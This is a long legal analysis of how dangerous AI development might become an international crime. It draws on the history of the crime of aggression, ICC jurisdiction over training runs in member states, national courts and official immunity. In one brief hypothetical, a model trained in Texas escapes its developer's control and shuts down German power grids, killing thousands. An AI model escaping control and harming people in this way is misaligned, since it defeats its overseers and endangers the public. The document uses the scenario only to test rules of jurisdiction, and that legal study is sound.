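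Campaigners could instead try to add AI to the convention on crimes against humanity that governments are already preparing. The International Union for Conservation of Nature and the American Branch of the International Law Association want it to cover environmental destruction. Rohini Mehta (2026), in *Criminalising Catastrophe*, finds the aim laudable but thinks the proposal has the same structural problems as the Rome Statute, on which the convention is based. Even with an AI clause, prosecutors would still have to prove an attack on civilians.

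Separate treaties have sometimes prepared the way for a crime's inclusion in the Rome Statute. In 1973 the UN General Assembly adopted a convention declaring apartheid a crime against humanity. The United States and its main allies never joined, and nobody was tried under the convention while apartheid lasted. But in 1998 states included apartheid in the Statute's list of crimes against humanity, and that provision now binds every member of the Court, including Western governments that had refused to sign the convention.

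## What does the twenty-year path of the crime of aggression show?

Prosecutors could not bring a charge of aggression until twenty years after the Rome Statute named the crime. To make the charge possible, governments accepted limits that prevent the Court from prosecuting the leaders of any nuclear-armed state for aggression unless the Security Council refers the case.

Governments have made international criminal law much faster than the twenty years aggression took, in one case in about six weeks. They did so after a war or a massacre had begun, and mostly to try other countries' leaders. An AI crime would start with less to build on than aggression had. The histories of these crimes are about war, so applying them to AI is an inference.

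### From a name to a crime

The Nuremberg judges called aggressive war the "supreme international crime" in 1946, but governments then spent decades disagreeing about what counted as one. In 1954 the UN General Assembly shelved plans for a permanent criminal court until it had dealt with the definition of aggression. The definition it adopted in 1974 was meant to guide the Security Council in judging states, not to put individuals on trial.

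The states that met in Rome in 1998 could not agree on how to define aggression, or on whether the Court should need the Security Council's permission to try it. They still listed it as a crime in the Court's statute, but barred the Court from trying it until members had settled both questions.

*Identifying the Rough Edges of the Kampala Compromise* (Manson, 2010) describes the decade of work that followed. By June 2010, when members met in Kampala, Uganda, the definition, which reused most of the 1974 text, was the least controversial part of the package. The harder question was when the Court could apply it. Members agreed at about twenty past midnight on the last night.

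Earlier drafts would have let the prosecutor proceed only if the Security Council had found that a state had committed aggression, or had at least given the go-ahead. Under the final text, the prosecutor must check whether the Council has made such a finding. If it makes none within six months, the prosecutor can proceed with the approval of the Court's pre-trial judges. Manson sees this as a remarkable concession by Britain and France, the Court's members that hold a veto on the Council.

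Members also disagreed about ratification. Some wanted the amendment to bind every member once seven-eighths had ratified it, and were prepared to wait for that. Others feared that seven-eighths would never ratify. The conference chose the rule that lets each member decide for itself whether to be bound.

Even then, the Court could not prosecute the new crime. Thirty members had to ratify the amendments, a year had to pass, and the members had to decide together, after 1 January 2017, to let the Court begin. Liechtenstein ratified first, in May 2012, and Palestine became the thirtieth in June 2016. In December 2017 the members decided by consensus that the Court could begin on 17 July 2018, the twentieth anniversary of the Rome Statute.

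### What agreement cost

Article 15 bis, which governs aggression cases not referred by the Security Council, gives the Court much narrower jurisdiction than it has over the other core crimes. In these cases, the Court cannot try a non-member's nationals, or anyone for aggression committed on a non-member's territory. A member can also opt out by sending the Court a declaration, as Kenya did in 2015 and Guatemala in 2018.

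The 2017 decision narrowed the rules further. According to GIPA's *Questions & Answers* (2025), a small group of members insisted on adding an interpretation under which both the attacking state and its victim must have ratified the amendments. GIPA, which campaigns for wider jurisdiction, notes that others think a resolution cannot override the Statute and that one ratification is enough.

If Spain invaded Portugal, the Court could try Spain's leaders, because both countries have ratified the aggression amendments. If France invaded Spain, the Court could not try France's leaders on the 2017 interpretation, because France has not ratified them. Ukraine ratified the amendments and joined the Court on 1 January 2025, but the Court cannot try Vladimir Putin for the invasion itself because Russia is not a member. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Could Putin Stand Trial for Invading Ukraine?* (2026) explains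 that the Court's warrant for him concerns the deportation of Ukrainian children.

The bargain, reached after midnight, also left unclear whether the Court has power over members that have not ratified. Manson points out that opting out makes little sense if a member is exempt until it ratifies. Yet the Kampala resolution lets members opt out before ratifying, which suggests that the Court might already have power over them. Neither Kenya nor Guatemala had ratified when it opted out.

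*The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (ICC Assembly of States Parties, 2025) reports that 49 of the Court's 125 members have ratified the amendments. Equipo Nizkor's *Ratification Status* (2026) lists 48 states as of March 2026, none of which ratified after May 2025. One of them, Niger, will leave the Court in June 2027. Germany is the only member with a significant AI industry to have ratified the amendments, as was also the case with the ban on biological weapons.

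*The Nuremberg Academy contextualises the ICC ASP special session* (Gavira Díaz and Petrossian, 2025) attributes the slow pace to procedure and politics, not lack of interest, and notes that no other amendment to the Statute has more ratifications. But Britain and France have not ratified the aggression amendments, and the United States, Russia and China are not members of the Court. Without a Security Council referral, the Court cannot try the leaders of any of the Council's five permanent members for aggression. By July 2025 the Court had not opened an investigation into the crime.

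If an AI crime came with the same terms, the Court could not try American or Chinese developers even for a training run in Berlin, which would settle the dispute about non-members in their favour.

### The attempt to change the rules in 2025

Members had agreed at Kampala to review the aggression rules seven years after they took effect. In April 2025 Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu proposed replacing them with something close to the Court's ordinary rules. The Court would have jurisdiction if either the state where the crime took place or the suspect's own state had ratified. The proposal would remove the opt-out and the exclusion of non-members but keep the definition of the crime. The Assembly of States Parties lists 37 states, including the sponsors, as friends of the proposal. That was fewer than half of the 84 votes needed to adopt it without consensus.

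The sponsors also had to choose how the change would take effect. GIPA's *Harmonizing the ICC’s Jurisdiction over all Four Rome Statute Crimes* (2024) had set out two options. Members could delete the restrictions, but this would probably need ratification by seven-eighths of members, which GIPA considers almost impossible. Or they could rewrite the restrictions under the rule for new crimes, so that each member could ratify for itself, but members that refused might then keep their protection under that rule. The sponsors chose to rewrite the restrictions, and some governments replied that a change to the Court's jurisdiction had to follow the seven-eighths rule.

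France, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand led the opposition. Ten days before the session, they circulated a rival text that would have postponed the question until two-thirds of members had ratified the existing amendments. They said members were not close to consensus and needed more time. Some also worried about having to change their national laws, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *Bridging the Jurisdictional Gap*.

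The special session took place in New York from 7 to 9 July 2025, a month after the United States sanctioned four of the Court's judges. The American delegation, attending as an observer, threatened further action unless the Court dropped its investigations and warrants against the United States and Israel. The Coalition for the ICC reports that a majority of the states that spoke in the informal talks supported the change. Its supporters did not force a vote, and members put off the decision.

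The final resolution, adopted by consensus, commits members to "strengthening the jurisdiction of the Court" over aggression. Members set up a subgroup to continue the work and scheduled a two-day meeting for 2027 and a special session of up to five days for 2029. Both are due to take place in New York, where American visa restrictions and sanctions could keep some delegations away, and every absence would make the 84 votes harder to reach. The ICC has said that moving the 2026 Assembly to The Hague sets no precedent.

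### Law made in a hurry

American, British, French and Soviet negotiators met in London in late June 1945 and signed the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal on 8 August. The charter was the first to define aggressive war as a crime for which individuals could stand trial. The trial opened that November.

The Security Council moved almost as quickly on Yugoslavia. In February 1993 it decided to create a tribunal and asked the UN secretary-general for a plan, and on 25 May it adopted the resulting statute. The statute covered war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, but left out aggression. The tribunal did not stop the killing, and the Srebrenica massacre took place two years after the Council adopted the statute.

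Genocide is the best example of a new crime that began without a definition. The Polish lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined the word in a 1944 book, and the UN General Assembly adopted the Genocide Convention in 1948. But no international court held a genocide trial under the Convention's definition until the 1990s.

The newest example is the Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine, which is meant to fill the gap that Article 15 bis left. Ukrinform's *Committee of Ministers of Council of Europe approves agreement to establish Special Tribunal* dates the tribunal's founding agreement between Ukraine and the Council of Europe to 25 June 2025, three years and four months after Russia's full-scale invasion. The tribunal will use the Kampala definition, and its authority comes from Ukraine's right to try crimes committed on its territory.

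On 15 May 2026, 36 countries and the European Union declared that they intended to join the committee that will run the tribunal, according to the Council of Europe's *Special Tribunal for Ukraine*. The agreement on the committee is not yet in force. More than 16 participants must first complete their national procedures, and the largest contributors must agree to start (Council of Europe, *135th Session of the Committee of Ministers*, 2026).

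On 25 November, Ukraine became the tenth state to finish joining the agreement on the tribunal's Management Committee, after Britain, Estonia, Iceland, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden, according to h.ua's *Рада ратифікувала приєднання України до угоди про Керівний комітет Спеціального трибуналу* (2026). President Zelensky signed the law three days later. h.ua reports that the tribunal should begin work in The Hague in 2027, starting with contracts and hiring. The Netherlands has offered to host it for as long as it operates, according to the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service.

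Putin is unlikely to stand trial there soon. *Meanwhile in Ukraine* explains that judges cannot confirm an indictment against a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister until that person leaves office or the state waives the immunity. Prosecutors can still gather evidence and publish their allegations. The chief executive of an AI company would not have this immunity.

| Law or court | Starting point | Text agreed | First international trial |
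|---|---|---|---|
| Nuremberg Charter | London talks open, June 1945 | August 1945 | November 1945 |
| Yugoslavia tribunal | Security Council asks for a plan, February 1993 | May 1993 | 1996 |
| Ukraine tribunal | Full-scale invasion, February 2022 | June 2025 | None yet |
| Genocide Convention | Lemkin's book, 1944 | December 1948 | 1997 |
| Aggression at the Court | Listed in the Rome Statute, July 1998 | June 2010, usable from July 2018 | None yet |

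### Why some cases went faster

In all the faster cases, an atrocity had already happened or was under way, so nobody had to persuade governments that the danger was real. In two of them, negotiators also had definitions to copy. The Yugoslavia tribunal applied existing law, and the Ukraine tribunal had the Kampala text.

Existing definitions cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the Allies had hardly any for aggression in 1945. Germany had renounced aggressive war in a 1928 treaty, but no treaty made individuals criminally liable for starting one. The Allies wrote the definition themselves in about six weeks. This is the most encouraging precedent for advocates of an AI crime, but the four Allied governments had just won a war and already held many of the defendants.

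An atrocity and a clear definition are also not enough without a willing coalition. By May 2014 the war in Syria had killed well over 100,000 people, and the law already defined the crimes. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to refer Syria to the International Criminal Court, but Russia and China vetoed the referral.

Coalitions form more easily when the law will apply to someone else. The Nuremberg Charter covered only people who had acted for the European Axis countries. Britain, France and Australia all resisted wider rules on aggression at the Court in 2025, then in 2026 backed a tribunal that can try only aggression against Ukraine. They gave other reasons for resisting, such as the lack of consensus, but the Ukraine tribunal carries little risk for their own leaders, while the wider rules could one day apply to them.

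Aggression may be an unusually slow case. In December 2019 the Rome Statute's members made it a war crime to starve civilians in a civil war, about two years after Switzerland proposed it. But the statute already covered starvation in wars between countries, and hardly any government wanted to defend the practice. An AI crime looks more like aggression, because several governments would be voting on whether to expose their own officials and companies to prosecution.

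### How long could an AI crime take?

States listed aggression as a crime in the Rome Statute in 1998. Even with the Nuremberg convictions and a 24-year-old UN definition to draw on, they needed twelve years to agree on a text and eight more to bring it into use. An AI crime would have no past trials and no agreed definition. Governments would also have to agree that the conduct is wrong. Hardly any state defends invading its neighbours, but many fund AI research and compete to attract AI companies.

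If an AI crime took as long as aggression, and members listed it at the end of 2027, the Court could not use it until the end of 2047. Members will hold their next special session on aggression in three years. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly fears human extinction within that time if AI development continues unchecked.

Campaigners could copy the approach taken to aggression in 1998 and ask members to list an AI crime first and define it later. Listing the crime would commit governments to negotiate without committing them to a result, which may be easier to accept. Listing aggression kept the subject under discussion for twelve years. But the states at Rome were founding a court and could include an unfinished crime in a much larger bargain. An AI crime would now need 84 votes on its own, and nobody could be charged with it until members had agreed on the definition.

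An AI disaster could greatly speed up the creation of a new crime if it frightened governments that now compete with one another, though the crime would come too late to cover that disaster. But a disaster might not produce a coalition. If the model came from an American or Chinese laboratory, that country could veto a Security Council tribunal. The outcome might then be closer to Syria in 2014, when Russia and China vetoed a referral to the International Criminal Court, than to Yugoslavia in 1993, when the Council created a tribunal.

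Some legal work done before a disaster could still be useful after it. The Court could not use the 2010 definition of aggression against Russia's leaders, but it was ready when Ukraine and its allies wanted a tribunal. Ukraine's criminal code already punished aggressive war when the invasion began, so the accused cannot say their conduct was legal there at the time. If a few governments agreed on a definition of reckless AI development now and wrote it into their own laws, a later tribunal could try people who had broken those laws before the disaster.

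## Could the Court try foreigners who train models on a member state's soil?

The International Criminal Court could probably try Americans who carried out an illegal training run in a data centre in a member state, even though the United States has never joined. If they did all the work at home, the Court could probably try them only if the crime required actual harm and some of that harm happened in a member state. It normally could not try them for a crime defined as creating a danger, so companies could avoid the Court by moving their training to non-member states.

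This assumes that the member state has accepted the new crime, which each member may refuse to do, and that the amendment does not exempt non-members. No court has decided where a training run legally takes place, so the answer has to be inferred from the Rome Statute, the Court's rulings on other crimes and its prosecutor's policy on cyber operations.

### The American objection

Under Article 12(2) of the Rome Statute, the Court can try a crime if the state where "the conduct in question occurred" is a member, or if the accused is a national of a member. According to the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025), the suspect's nationality is irrelevant once the territorial condition is met.

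This rule has already affected Americans. In March 2020 the Court's appeal judges allowed the prosecutor to investigate alleged torture by American personnel in Afghanistan and at secret CIA prisons in Poland, Romania and Lithuania, all of them member states. In 2021 the prosecutor gave that part of the investigation low priority, and no American has faced charges.

The US government argues that the Court has no power over Americans because the United States did not join. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2024) calls this the "treaty-based objection". A treaty creates rights and duties only for the states that join it, so, on this argument, a court created by a treaty cannot affect a state outside it.

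The usual reply is that a state can already punish foreigners for crimes on its own soil. Norway can try an American who robs a bank in Oslo without Washington's consent. By joining the Court, Norway lets international judges use this power, and the United States takes on no duty. Lawyers call this the delegation theory. *The Delegation Theory and the International Criminal Court’s Jurisdiction*, an article in a student law journal, describes it as the mainstream view, though not the only one. 9BR Chambers (2019), a group of London barristers, noted that the prosecutor's office had relied on it.

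American courts have also tried foreigners under treaties that their home countries had not joined. In 1989 a jury in Washington convicted Fawaz Yunis, a Lebanese man who had hijacked a Jordanian airliner in Beirut. One of the laws he broke implemented a treaty on hostage-taking that Lebanon had not joined. The precedent is imperfect because Americans were on the plane, which gave the United States its own link to the crime.

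Critics of the theory reply that handing a case to an international court is different from trying it at home. A Norwegian verdict on an American soldier settles one case, while a verdict from The Hague may look like a judgment on American policy by a court the United States rejected. In *The Issue of ICC Jurisdiction over Nationals of Non-Consenting, Non-Party States*, Sekulow and Ash (2020) try to refute the international lawyer Dapo Akande's defence of the Court's power. Cormier, in *The Jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court over Nationals of Non-States Parties*, sides with the Court in almost every situation the Statute covers, relying on delegation and on the consent that states imply by joining the United Nations.

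The objection is strongest when the accused was carrying out government policy and weaker for the staff of a private company. But if the US government had licensed or paid for the training run, it could still argue that a trial would condemn American policy.

Delegation also suits an AI crime reasonably well. Norway could ban large training runs on its territory and enforce the ban against everyone there, even if international law did not treat such runs as a crime. It would therefore have a power to delegate to the Court. But a state cannot delegate more power than it has, so the Court's jurisdiction would depend on how much of the work the state can fairly treat as happening on its soil.

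### How much of the crime must happen there?

The Court's leading decisions on this question concern the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. More than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh in 2017 to escape violence by Myanmar's army. Bangladesh is a member of the Court but Myanmar is not, and the soldiers acted only inside Myanmar.

In 2018 the prosecutor asked the judges whether the Court could act anyway. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor (2018) argued that crossing an international border was an essential element of deportation, and that this element had occurred in Bangladesh. In September a majority agreed. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), they held that the Court can act if "at least one legal element" of a crime, or part of the crime, takes place in a member state.

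The Rohingya had crossed the border into Bangladesh and the accused had not, so the Court can try people who never set foot in a member state. But the ruling depended on the Statute defining deportation across a border separately from forcibly moving people within a country. If the army had driven the Rohingya into another part of Myanmar, no element of the crime would have occurred in Bangladesh.

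A different panel authorised the investigation in the International Criminal Court's *Decision pursuant to Article 15 of the Statute* (2019). The judges read "conduct" in Article 12 as the physical side of the crime, which for some crimes includes its consequences. They gave the example of killing, which consists of an act and a death. Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem (2026) conclude in *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes*, a Chatham House paper, that the Court would have jurisdiction if someone outside the member states killed a person inside one.

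### What the prosecutor's cyber policy adds

Hackers raise the same problem as AI companies, because one operation can involve people, machines and victims in several countries. The prosecutor's office published its draft policy on such cases in March 2025 and the final version on 3 December. It describes how the office reads the law on the existing crimes and does not bind the judges. The draft took these positions:

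- **Start and finish:** A crime takes place both where the conduct begins and where it is completed. If someone in one country hacks a hospital in another and injures patients, the Court can act if either country is a member.
- **Several countries at once:** The same rule applies when conduct takes place in more than two countries, as it may with cloud computing.
- **Transit:** The office did not expect to claim jurisdiction just because data had passed through a member state's cables or servers.
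- **Effects:** Some states claim power over conduct abroad that merely has effects on their territory. The office took no position on this, because it thought the Court's existing rules were flexible enough for most cases.
- **Remote helpers:** At a minimum, the Court can try a person abroad who helps to commit a crime in a member state.

Wilmshurst and colleagues confirm that the final version kept the position on transit. They call the claim to jurisdiction over effects controversial and urge the Court to be conservative, because the Statute was a carefully negotiated compromise and member states would resent a broad reading. CircleID's *ICC Cyber-Enabled Crimes and DNS Abuse*, by the law professor Joanna Kulesza, also describes the final approach as restricted, but notes that the Court could still act in a widely spread case if the online conduct was an integral part of the crime.

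The policy commits the office to investigating crimes committed in the course of business in the same way as other crimes.

### Where does a training run take place?

Suppose an American company trains a model on rented chips in Norway. Its engineers start and monitor the run from San Francisco, its chief executive approves it in Seattle, and people all over the world use the model.

The chips are the clearest link, because the calculations that make up training happen in Norway. The exception for transit would not apply, since the servers do far more than pass data along. In its comments on the draft, Human Rights Watch (2025) asked the prosecutor's office for clearer rules on data stored or processed on servers in a member state. Such rules would matter for AI because training is an extreme case of processing.

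The engineers in San Francisco would probably count as acting in Norway too. The draft policy cites *Shehabi v Bahrain*, a 2024 case in which two Bahraini dissidents in Britain alleged that Bahrain had hacked their laptops. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that someone who manipulates a computer in the United Kingdom from abroad acts both in the United Kingdom and in the country where they are.

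The table applies these positions to a crime of training a model above a limit. In each row, the link named is the only link to a member state.

| Link to a member state | Would it be enough for the Court? |
|---|---|
| The chips that do the training | Almost certainly |
| Engineers who start and control the run | Probably |
| An executive who orders the run | Unclear |
| Researchers who designed the method months earlier | Unclear, and probably not if the crime covers only training |
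| Cables that carry the data | No |
| People who use the finished model | No, unless the crime also covers supply |

It is unclear whether the Court could try the executive, because the draft policy covers someone abroad who assists a crime in a member state but not someone in a member state who assists a crime abroad. According to the draft, the Court had not yet ruled on its jurisdiction over accomplices.

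A broader definition of the crime would change some of these answers. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence. If the crime covered such research, a researcher in Paris who designed a forbidden method would commit the whole offence in France, wherever the chips were.

### An American data centre in Norway or Britain

American companies already use large AI data centres in member states. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to pay a venture between Britain's Nscale and Norway's Aker about $6.2 billion over five years for AI computing at Narvik, in northern Norway. The same month Microsoft and Nscale announced a site at Loughton, near London, with more than 23,000 Nvidia chips. 23,000 chips running at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for Nvidia's older H100 would exceed the draft treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in about 12 hours.

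If an American company used a site like Narvik for an illegal training run, and Norway had accepted the crime, the territorial link would be about as strong as possible. The Court could try American engineers who worked at the site. It could probably also try colleagues who controlled the chips from the United States, and executives who ordered the run from there.

The owner's staff would be easier to reach, because they would be working in Norway and many would be nationals of member states, but they would be harder to convict. A landlord who supplies electricity and chips to a tenant is at most an accomplice, and Article 25 normally requires an accomplice to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. A site manager who wanted only the rent would probably lack that purpose.

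At Loughton, Britain could block any prosecution by refusing to accept the crime.

### Google DeepMind in London

Google DeepMind's researchers work in a member state, but many of Google's data centres are in the United States, so a team in London could start an illegal training run on chips in Iowa.

Under the draft policy, the crime would begin in London and continue in Iowa. If Britain had accepted the crime, the Court could try the members of the team who started and controlled the run, whatever their nationality. The Court might also be able to try a manager at Google's headquarters in California who ordered the run, for taking part from abroad in a crime committed partly in Britain.

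Using foreign chips would therefore not protect a company whose engineers stayed in London. The Court would also have jurisdiction over the British engineers through their nationality, even if they flew to Iowa and started the run there. Their American colleagues could escape the Court's jurisdiction by doing the same.

However, spreading the work could help the defence if Britain refused to accept the crime. Google also has a data centre at Hanau, near Frankfurt. If Germany accepted the crime and the London team used the chips there, the Court could treat the run as committed in Germany, but the bar in Article 121(5) would still cover crimes committed in Britain. If starting the run in London is enough to place the crime in Britain, it may also be enough to trigger the bar. A broad reading of "territory" would then widen both the Court's power and the exemption.

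Judges could avoid this result by applying the bar only to crimes that took place wholly or mainly in the state that refused. An amendment could also settle the problem in one sentence. No source on AI or cyber operations discusses it.

### A model trained in the United States

Suppose an American company trains a model in Texas, with all its staff in the United States. The model escapes the company's control and shuts down power grids in Germany, and thousands of people die.

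If the crime were causing mass death through reckless AI development, the 2019 decision would support jurisdiction because the deaths would be part of the crime and would have happened in a member state, as with a missile fired across a border.

If the crime were training above a limit, the company would have completed it in Texas before anyone in Germany was hurt. But the draft policy suggests that the Court may base jurisdiction on where a result occurred, even when the legal definition of the crime does not require that result, if the result was in fact an intrinsic part of the crime. Relevant factors include how directly the conduct caused the harm and how grave the harm was.

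Thousands of deaths would easily be grave enough, but the causal link would be weaker than in the draft's example, where a hacker targets a hospital and its patients suffer as a result. The company in Texas did not target Germany, and the model might have escaped months after training, perhaps because a customer had modified it. A cautious court would probably treat the German deaths as an effect of the crime and not as part of it.

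If the model harms nobody, the prosecutor cannot point to a result in Germany and would have to argue that the danger itself existed there.

### Where is a danger?

A model trained in Texas that might kill everyone also endangers people in Berlin. If a crime takes place wherever it puts someone in danger, training such a model is a crime committed in every country. The Court could then try people at any laboratory in the world that trained one, even if only one small member state had accepted the crime.

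Judges would be unlikely to count every endangered person as a territorial link, because that would give the Court much of the power that the Rome conference refused it in 1998. Germany wanted the Court to have universal jurisdiction, the power to try crimes with no link to any particular state. South Korea proposed a compromise that would also have let the Court act if the victims' own state, or the state holding the suspect, had joined. The conference kept only the links of territory and the suspect's nationality.

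National courts have faced a smaller version of the problem, most clearly in Germany. In 2000 the Federal Court of Justice held that Germany could prosecute Fredrick Töben, an Australian who denied the Holocaust on a website based in Australia. The offence required statements capable of disturbing the public peace, and the court found that his could do so in Germany. In 2014 the same court held that a man who had uploaded Nazi symbols to YouTube from the Czech Republic had not committed an offence in Germany, because the law on such symbols punished their display whether or not any particular danger followed.

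The difference suggests that drafters face a trade-off. A crime of training above a compute limit is like the YouTube case. The prosecutor would not have to show that anyone was in danger, so the crime would take place only where people do the training. A crime of creating a serious danger of mass death is closer to Töben's case, because a prosecutor could argue that the danger is a result and exists wherever the threatened people live. But the prosecutor would have to prove the danger, which experts dispute, and the judges would still have to accept a link to every country at once.

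The Court's 2018 decision gives this argument a little support. The judges suggested that Myanmar might also be committing a crime by preventing the Rohingya from returning home, since they were suffering in Bangladesh as a result. On that reasoning, part of the crime would take place where the victims were. But those victims were an identifiable group who had already suffered, while most people endangered by a secret training run would know nothing about it.

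A more practical answer would be for the crime to include an act with a clear location. Drug laws punish importing and selling as well as manufacture, so a country can prosecute traffickers whose laboratories are abroad. An AI crime could similarly cover knowingly supplying an illegally trained model to users in a member state. The EU's AI Act already regulates this way, covering companies outside the EU that put models on its market.

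Under such a rule, an American company that sold its model in Germany would commit part of the crime there, much as the border crossing placed part of the deportation in Bangladesh. The company could avoid the charge by blocking German users, but it would lose its German sales. The rule would not cover a company that kept its model for its own research, even though an unsold model can also escape.

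### Moving the training

Companies could also avoid the territorial link by training models outside the Court's member states. The United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates are not members, and all have data centres. In May 2025 OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt AI cluster in Abu Dhabi. Most American companies would need to do little more than keep their largest training runs in the United States.

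A new crime takes effect only a year after a state ratifies it, so foreign developers would have plenty of warning. A company with chips at Narvik could use that year to move its training to Texas, then use the Norwegian chips to run finished models for customers. A ban on training alone would not cover that use.

Developers might not escape the Court's jurisdiction by moving to sea. Article 12 treats a ship as part of the state that registered it, and the three largest ship registers belong to Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, all members of the Court. A floating data centre under one of those flags would count as a member's territory. Article 12 mentions only ships and aircraft, so it would not clearly cover the data centres that several companies want to put into orbit. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and for an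 American company that state would usually be the United States.

Moving only the chips out of member states would not avoid the Court's jurisdiction if the engineers stayed in one, since they could commit part of the crime there. Even if the engineers moved too, the Court could still try those who were nationals of a member that had accepted the amendment. If Britain had ratified, the Court could try a British researcher in Abu Dhabi, though not an American colleague there, unless the amendment exempted work in non-member states.

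## Could national courts try the crime instead?

Once a country's legislature had made dangerous AI training a crime, its courts could try anyone who did it on the country's soil and any citizen who did it abroad. They have no accepted authority to try a foreigner for a training run abroad. Governments could create that authority with a treaty requiring each member either to prosecute the suspects it found or to hand them over to a country that would.

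No country appears to have a law that imprisons people for developing frontier AI, though a bill in the US Congress would create one. No court has heard such a case, so the rules that would apply have to be inferred from cases about torture, war crimes and hijacking.

### Universal jurisdiction

A state normally needs a link to a crime to punish it, such as the place where the crime happened or the nationality of the suspect or victim. Universal jurisdiction, which Germany wanted the Court to have in 1998, removes that requirement for certain crimes. In 2025, for example, a Finnish court sentenced Yan Petrovsky, a Russian, to life in prison for war crimes in eastern Ukraine. According to TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2026* (2026), a survey by human rights groups, this was the first conviction under universal jurisdiction for crimes in that war. Petrovsky has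 appealed.

The power can come from custom, meaning what states generally do and accept as law. Piracy is the oldest example. Pirates attack ships of many nations on seas that no state owns, so any state that catches them may try them. States later came to accept a similar power over genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes.

It can also come from a treaty. Under the 1984 Convention against Torture, each member country must make torture a crime. If a suspected torturer is found on its territory, the country must either extradite them or send the case to its own prosecutors. Lawyers call this the duty to prosecute or extradite. Treaties on hijacking and hostage-taking impose the same duty.

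### Why AI development has neither basis

No treaty requires states to prosecute reckless AI developers, and no rule of customary international law allows them to try foreigners for AI work done abroad. Such a rule would need many governments to claim this power and others to accept it, but governments mostly encourage AI development. Even for aggression, which the Nuremberg judges punished, it is not clear that every national court has jurisdiction. German courts can try aggression committed abroad only if the accused is German or the attack was directed against Germany.

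Michael Sang Correa, a Gambian, belonged to a death squad that tortured people suspected of plotting a coup in 2006. When prosecutors in Colorado charged him, he argued that it was unfair to try a foreigner for acts in another country. The judge replied that Correa had fair warning, because the American statute implemented a worldwide treaty and because everyone condemns torture. In 2025 a jury convicted him, and he received 67.5 years in prison. An American engineer charged in Oslo over a training run in Texas could truthfully say that no worldwide treaty prohibited it and that not everyone condemned it.

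The best argument for prosecuting foreign developers anyway is that states may punish some foreign conduct that threatens their own security, such as counterfeiting their currency. A government that feared extinction could argue that a training run abroad was a far greater threat than forged banknotes. But the same argument would let any government prosecute any frontier laboratory, which amounts to universal jurisdiction that states never agreed to. The developer's government would probably protest and refuse extradition, and it might sue.

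### What a national case needs

Prosecutors first need a national statute that defines the crime. In 2006 Britain's highest court heard the case of protesters who had broken into an air base before the Iraq war and claimed to be preventing aggression. The judges accepted that aggression was a crime under international law, but held that it was not a crime in English law because Parliament had never made it one. An AI crime added to the Rome Statute would likewise not be a crime in English law until Parliament made it one.

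A legislature would also have more freedom if it wrote its own statute. Chatham House notes that national systems can set a mental element lower than intent, so a parliament could punish recklessness without needing the Assembly's agreement. Accomplices would also be easier to convict in some countries. In Britain, a person who intends to assist can be guilty even if they are indifferent to whether the crime happens. A data centre manager who knowingly rented out chips for an illegal training run, and cared only about the rent, might be guilty under that rule but not under the Rome Statute's.

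Many countries also will not open a case unless the suspect is present or likely to arrive, though some hold trials without the accused. Correa, for example, was living in the United States when immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. Under such rules, an engineer who never left California would be safe from a foreign trial, but one who travelled to conferences in Paris or Vancouver might not be.

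Finally, a senior prosecutor often has to approve the case. In December 2009 a London magistrate issued an arrest warrant for Tzipi Livni, Israel's former foreign minister, at the request of private lawyers. Parliament then changed the law to require private applicants to get the consent of the director of public prosecutions for warrants of this kind. A similar rule for AI would stop campaigners from having a visiting chief executive arrested without a prosecutor's consent, but it would also let the government's lawyers block embarrassing cases.

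### Immunity for officials

Foreign courts cannot try certain serving leaders for any crime, however serious. This is called personal immunity, and it ends when they leave office. Other officials have functional immunity, which covers only what they did in their official role but lasts for life.

The leading case on personal immunity began in April 2000, when a Belgian judge issued a warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, over speeches that had allegedly incited the killing of Tutsis. Congo sued Belgium. In *Arrest Warrant of 11 April 2000* (2002), the International Court of Justice held by thirteen votes to three that the warrant violated the minister's immunity, even though the charges were war crimes and crimes against humanity. The court did not formally rule on universal jurisdiction, because Congo had dropped that complaint.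 In separate opinions, the court's president thought a state could not use universal jurisdiction against someone who was absent, while three other judges thought it could, with safeguards.

In July 2025, France's highest court followed the immunity ruling and cancelled a French warrant for Bashar al-Assad over chemical attacks in Syria in 2013, because he was still president when judges issued it. Lemos (2025), in *The French Court of Cassation Endorses Head of State Absolute Personal Immunity*, argues that the Nuremberg principles of 1946 had denied heads of state this protection. But Lemos concedes that the rule is now settled, since no state that sent comments to the International Law Commission in late 2024 and early 2025 challenged it. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi N°24-84.393* (2025) limits personal immunity to serving heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers. Assad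 had lost power before the ruling, and French judges issued a new warrant four days after it.

On the same day, the court narrowed functional immunity in the case of Adib Mayaleh, a former governor of Syria's central bank whom investigators accuse of helping the regime commit atrocities. The Cour de cassation's *Ruling of 25 July 2025* (2025) holds that officials cannot claim functional immunity when charged with genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. It relies partly on a February 2024 order by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which called this exception an indisputable part of customary law. Germany wrote the exception into law in June 2024. The national laws and judgments the French court cited were all European, so other governments might not accept its account of customary law.

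The French court's list of crimes does not include an AI crime. In 2021 the same court held that even torture was not an exception. The table shows how a French court would probably treat four people accused of an illegal training run in their own country, compared with people in the same positions accused of a crime against humanity. It assumes that France has made the AI crime an offence and claimed jurisdiction over it.

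| Accused | Crime against humanity | AI crime, without a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Serving president | Immune | Immune |
| Former president | Not immune | Probably immune for official acts |
| Director of a government laboratory | Not immune | Probably immune for official acts |
| Chief executive of a private company | Not immune | Not immune |

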